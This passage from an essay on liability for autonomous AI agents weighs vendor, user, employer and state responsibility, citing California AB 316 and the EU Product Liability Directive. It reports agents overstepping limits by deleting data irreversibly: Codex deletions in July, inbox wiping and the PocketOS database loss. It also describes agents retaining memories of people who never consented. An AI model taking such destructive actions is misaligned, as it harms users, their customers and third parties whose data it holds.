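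This argument is weaker for Dots. OpenAI runs the dot's computer and browser as well as the check on its actions, so it cannot say that the customer removed the sandbox. The customer decides which apps to connect and what to approve, but does not have to type a command-line flag whose name warns of the danger.

Vendors can prevent more harm than any one user can, and more easily. OpenAI wrote Codex's prompts and gave its most dangerous flag a friendly alias. It could trace the July deletions to a single fault because it had reports from several people, while each victim knew only of their own case. When Anthropic switched to automatic review, it changed the protection of most new users in one day. Anthropic's study of paid testers also makes it hard for a vendor to treat a click as proof that the user understood and accepted the risk.

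Still, it isn't always clear who the vendor is. Steinberger used OpenAI's coding agent to write OpenClaw and recommended running it on Anthropic's Claude Opus. If such an agent wipes an inbox, the wrong action came from the model, and Steinberger's program allowed it. The user's instructions may matter too. OpenAI says Codex's automatic reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough, so careless instructions can weaken the vendor's safeguard.

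Employers can forbid full access through managed settings. If a manager expects twice as much work from agents, an employee who turns off permission prompts isn't choosing freely. A company that sets such a target should be responsible for the access its staff grant as a result.

An employer may also grant access by doing nothing. When OpenAI launched Dots, it left them off in companies' Enterprise workspaces until an administrator turned them on. Since 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, they have been on there and in eligible education and healthcare workspaces unless an administrator opts out. Each employee still has to create a dot and connect it to something, but an employer that overlooked the notice has allowed employees to do so without deciding to.

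The argument for state action is that vendors who add a delay or an extra check may lose customers to those who do not, and a legal minimum would remove that disadvantage. Two laws that take effect in 2026 partly address the problem by dealing with liability.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. This removes an excuse that both vendors and users might otherwise use, but the law does not settle how to divide the blame between them.

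The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a person harmed by a software defect can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The harm can include destroyed or corrupted data, but only data that the person did not use professionally. A student whose agent erased her photographs might have a claim, while a business like PocketOS could not claim for its database. The student's compensation could be reduced if her own carelessness contributed to the loss, and a court might well consider it careless to have turned on full access. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which could exclude some personal agents.

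Neither law requires a particular safeguard, such as a sandbox or a delay before permanent deletion. There is a case for leaving out such requirements, because a government that had written detailed rules in January might have required human approval for every action, and approval fatigue would have made that ineffective. A requirement that deletions be reversible for two days would stay useful longer, because it does not depend on how people review an agent's actions.

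### People who never granted access

All these arguments about the user's choice assume that the user suffers the loss, but personal agents put other people's information at risk from the first day. Someone who connects an inbox gives the agent every message that friends, relatives and colleagues have sent. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, reports the concern that Muse could build a memory of people who never agreed to it. Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so a user will be able to copy a Dot into an email conversation with several other people.

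Altman also said at the Cisco summit that an AI could listen to a meeting, learn something useful and delete the recording, but that the legal system does not really support this. The other people in the meeting might reasonably object even if the recording is deleted, because the agent would keep what it had learned. A dot's user may be unable to help them, since Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as saying that users cannot currently view or delete individual dot memories.

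A user can accept the risk of losing his own photographs, but he cannot accept a risk on behalf of a friend whose medical news is in his inbox. OpenAI addressed its warnings to him, and the friend never saw them. Making the friend bear the loss would not make anyone more careful, because she had no setting to change and a backup cannot keep a secret from leaking. The responsibility has to fall on the people and companies who built the agent or gave it access.

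The fairest arrangement would let the injured person claim compensation from any party at fault and leave those parties to divide the cost afterwards. The injured person is unlikely to know whether the model, the software around it or the user's instructions caused the harm, and the user and the vendor hold the records that could show this. An individual user may also be unable to pay. The objection is that lawyers would pursue the richest company even when it was only slightly at fault, which could discourage vendors from giving agents useful access at all.

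The car-rental firms that lost their bookings in April were customers of PocketOS and had not dealt directly with Cursor, Anthropic or Railway over the agent. Their natural claim was against PocketOS, a small company that had just lost its own database. Railway could most easily have prevented the loss, by applying its 48-hour delay to every deletion, but it would have had to pay only if PocketOS could pass the claim on to it.
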